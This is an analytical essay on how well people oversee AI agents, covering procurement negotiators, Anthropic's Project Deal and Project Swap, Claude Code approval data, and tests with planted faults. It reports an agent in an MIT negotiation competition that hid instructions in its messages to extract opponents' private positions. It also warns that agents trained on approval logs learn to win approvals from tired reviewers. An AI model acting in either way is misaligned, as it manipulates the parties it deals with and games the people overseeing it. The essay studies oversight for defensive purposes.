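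The trade publication PYMNTS reports in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) that by July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI negotiators to make more binding supplier deals than any human team could handle. It also reports that companies were still working out how much authority to give the software. Liang and Xu list the controls used with such systems in practice: approval rules, databases for verifying costs, procedures for escalating difficult cases, and points where a person must sign. At Walmart's volume, buyers can hardly read every offer, so most of the oversight probably consists of limits that people set beforehand.

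The number of deals and the savings are poor measures of that oversight. Agents in Liang and Xu's simulations reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but those agreements include loss-making contracts that the weakest models accepted. Liu found that models rank in much the same order by how often they close deals as by how faithfully they serve the principal, yet almost half of the agreements breached a duty. A firm could therefore use the deal rate to choose between agents, but not to decide whether a particular contract is sound.

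Savings are also hard to interpret without a comparison. If nobody had negotiated a contract before, even a poor negotiating agent will probably save something. A 1.5% saving on price can come with a commitment to buy more than the firm can sell, which the savings figure doesn't show.

Some problems wouldn't show up in the terms. PYMNTS describes a competition led by MIT researchers, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the strongest agents hid instructions in its messages that tricked its opponents into revealing their private positions. A buyer who saw only the final price would have no reason to suspect this.

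### Two markets run by agents at Anthropic

Project Deal, the marketplace for Anthropic employees, let agents trade without approval after the initial interviews. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way. But the experiment measured whether people can tell a good deal from a poor one, which matters for approval.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Only one of the four markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants later exchanged the goods.

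| | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals (1 to 7, with 4 as even) | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher, possibly by chance |

The median item sold for $12, so the differences in price were about a fifth of the typical price. Participants saw the results of all four markets and ranked them before learning which was real or which model had represented them. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred the results they got with Opus. Statistical significance would have required at least 20. People may have noticed a small difference, but they didn't notice it reliably.

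These figures come from the company and cover employees who volunteered to trade their own belongings with colleagues. Buyers of industrial parts usually know more about prices. Still, two of the deals show what an approver might catch. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. Anyone asked to approve that purchase would have spotted the problem without an explanation. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. A seller asked to approve the $38 sale would have needed the prices of similar bikes, which an account of how the agent bargained wouldn't have included.

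Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured more directly how well agents represented people. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading. Agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how often the agent would have put two of them in the same order as the participant. The agents matched their users on 61% of pairs. Guessing would match about 50%, so the chat improved agreement by about 11 percentage points.

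Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the market fell short mainly because agents had too little information about their users, and less because they traded badly. This suggests that people should see what the agent has inferred about them before it starts trading. A participant could correct a wrong inference such as "prefers historical novels" in seconds, but would find it much harder to spot the mistake from a finished swap. Neither project tested such a check.

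Both projects also found that the choice of model affected results more than the user's instructions did. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. An approver who controls only the instructions may therefore have less influence over the price than whoever chose the model.

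### Managers who overrule forecasts and prices

Researchers have studied overrides of forecasts and prices in working companies for much longer. In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (2021), Fildes and Goodwin followed a pharmaceutical company for 15 years. Its managers believed they were making extensive use of their forecasting software, but they produced most forecasts by overriding it. The overrides took considerable effort and often made the forecasts less accurate, yet the practice continued for years. Fildes and Goodwin didn't vary what the company's planners saw, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have changed anything.

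*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts that varied whether merchants could overrule a data-driven decision tool. Overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, possibly because the tool had little history to learn from for those products, while merchants could draw on what they heard from customers.

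The experiment varied the merchants' authority but not the reasons they saw, so its result is more useful for deciding where to put an approver than for deciding what to show them.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, 2023), a study of clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, comes closest to testing an explanation. Software recommended reduced prices, which managers could override. Managers followed the recommendations more often when the software predicted that a product would sell out before the end of the sale. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to managers paying more attention to stock and sales than to revenue, which the software was designed to increase. Zara then made two changes that drew managers' attention to revenue. Managers followed the software more often, and revenue rose.

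This is encouraging, because revenue rose along with acceptance. The managers had apparently been judging the recommendations against a different goal from the software's, and a firm can correct that without explaining how the software calculates a price. But the measures encouraged managers to accept recommendations in general. If most of the recommendations were good, revenue could rise even if managers also accepted more of the bad ones. The buyer with a cancelled promotion has the opposite problem, because the agent is pursuing the right goal using an incorrect fact.

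### How users treat approval requests

The most detailed published figures on approvals in real use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

The figures can't establish that explanations make people more critical, even though a plan explains what the agent intends to do. Users see plans less often than requests for single actions, and they may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they have thought of something better. Most single actions are routine and deserve approval. An experiment would have to present the same work in both forms to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the content.

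Many users stop approving individual actions altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. This seems to be more common among experienced users. According to jc-aiwiki, a website of notes on AI research, an earlier Anthropic study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 or more sessions. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

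Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. Many of them may well do this, and it would be a sensible way to supervise an agent. But interruptions would rise even if people supervised no better than before, because users who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and have to interrupt it instead. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, also notes that manual approval is the default setting. Some users may have just needed time to find the setting they wanted all along.

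To see whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

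Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had let through, and missed only six that the testers had stopped. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start, which could explain part of that drop.

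The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on a real project may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is so low that a firm shouldn't assume its own approvers do much better. The experiment compared people with software and didn't vary the explanation, so it can't show whether a better explanation would have helped. A firm also needs to know how often the testers and the automated check refused harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report.

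Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two modes themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the automated check may not account for the whole difference.

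Lack of time is one reason to expect careless approvals. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic is an extreme case, but in any firm with many agents, approvers have to find time to read even a half-minute explanation, whereas participants in an experiment have usually set that time aside.

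### What an approval log can't reveal

Most firms with an approval step will have a log of what people approved, and it is tempting to use the approval rate as a measure of oversight. The rate depends on three things:

approval rate = q × U + (1 − q) × V

Here q is again the share of bad proposals, U is the unsafe approval rate and V is the legitimate approval rate. The log contains only the total. If 3% of proposals are bad, the following three approvers would have the same log.

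| What the approver does | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | All proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every proposal correctly | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Refuses only good proposals | 100% | 96.9% | 97% |

Claude Code's 97% approval rate could therefore come from excellent oversight or from none. The experiment with testers makes excellent oversight unlikely. If one request in a hundred were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of those, only about one refusal in 22 would stop something dangerous. The rest would block harmless actions, perhaps because the user had changed their mind.

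A trend in the log is also hard to interpret. If buyers refuse fewer offers this year than last, the agent may have improved, the buyers may have stopped reading, or new software may be blocking bad offers before anyone sees them. A change in the explanation could also reduce refusals by making the offers sound better.

People can also agree with an agent because it influenced them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The experimenters randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a log of the analysts' choices would have looked like independent agreement with the agent, even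 though a random draw had settled most of the decisions.

Training the agent on the log would make matters worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces weak oversight. If a firm rewarded its agent for every approved offer, the agent would learn to make offers that tired buyers approve.

### How a firm could test its own approvers

**Planting proposals with known faults** measures the unsafe approval rate directly. If a buyer approves a planted offer, the software stops it before it reaches the supplier and shows the buyer what was wrong. The test needs different kinds of faults, and some should depend on facts only the buyer knows, because software can already catch the rest.

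The firm can then randomly choose which buyers see explanations. Everyone should see the same terms and facts from the log, so that the explanation is the only difference. It is better to randomize by buyer than by offer, because a buyer who learns from one explanation that the agent relies on the marketing calendar will still ask about the calendar when the next offer comes without an explanation. This would make explanations look less useful than they are.

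Suppose the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 40%. If all decisions were independent, it would need about 170 planted faults in each group, or 340 in total. But some buyers are more careful than others, so ten decisions by one buyer are less informative than ten by different buyers. The number has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of planted faults each buyer sees and ρ is the correlation between one buyer's decisions. With 17 faults per buyer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.6, and the firm needs about 884 planted faults and 52 buyers. If one offer in 50 contains a planted fault and each buyer reviews forty offers a day, the test takes about 21 working days.

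A large retailer could do this alone. A firm with five buyers is too small to, but it could pool its results with other customers of the same software vendor, which is also in the best position to randomise the screen.

**A second buyer can review a random sample of past offers**, both approved and refused, without knowing the first buyer's decision. This shows how well buyers handle faults that nobody has thought of, which planted faults can't test, and how many good offers buyers refuse. But if only 1% of offers are bad, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten bad ones, far too few to compare two explanations.

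Forecasts need a somewhat different test, because planted faults accumulate slowly. A firm that signs off 400 product forecasts a month and plants a fault in one in 50 would take three and a half years to collect 340. But the firm eventually learns what demand was, whether or not the planner accepted the forecast. For every product that stayed in stock, it can compare the original forecast and the planner's version with actual sales. It could therefore show explanations to a randomly chosen group of planners and check whether their adjustments reduce the error more than other planners' adjustments do.

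**Randomising the recommendation** shows whether an explanation informs buyers or only steers them. The software could show two deals that the agent scores equally, such as $10.80 with 60 days to pay and $10.47 with 30 days, and randomly choose which one the agent recommends. Buyers who ignored the recommendation would match it about half the time. If buyers matched it 60% of the time without a written rationale and 85% with one, the rationale would be steering them towards an option that the software had picked at random.

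All these tests depend on buyers behaving as they normally would. The firm should tell buyers that it occasionally plants faults, but not when. It should use the results to judge the screen rather than individual buyers. If a missed fault could cost buyers their bonus, they would probably start refusing good offers to be safe.
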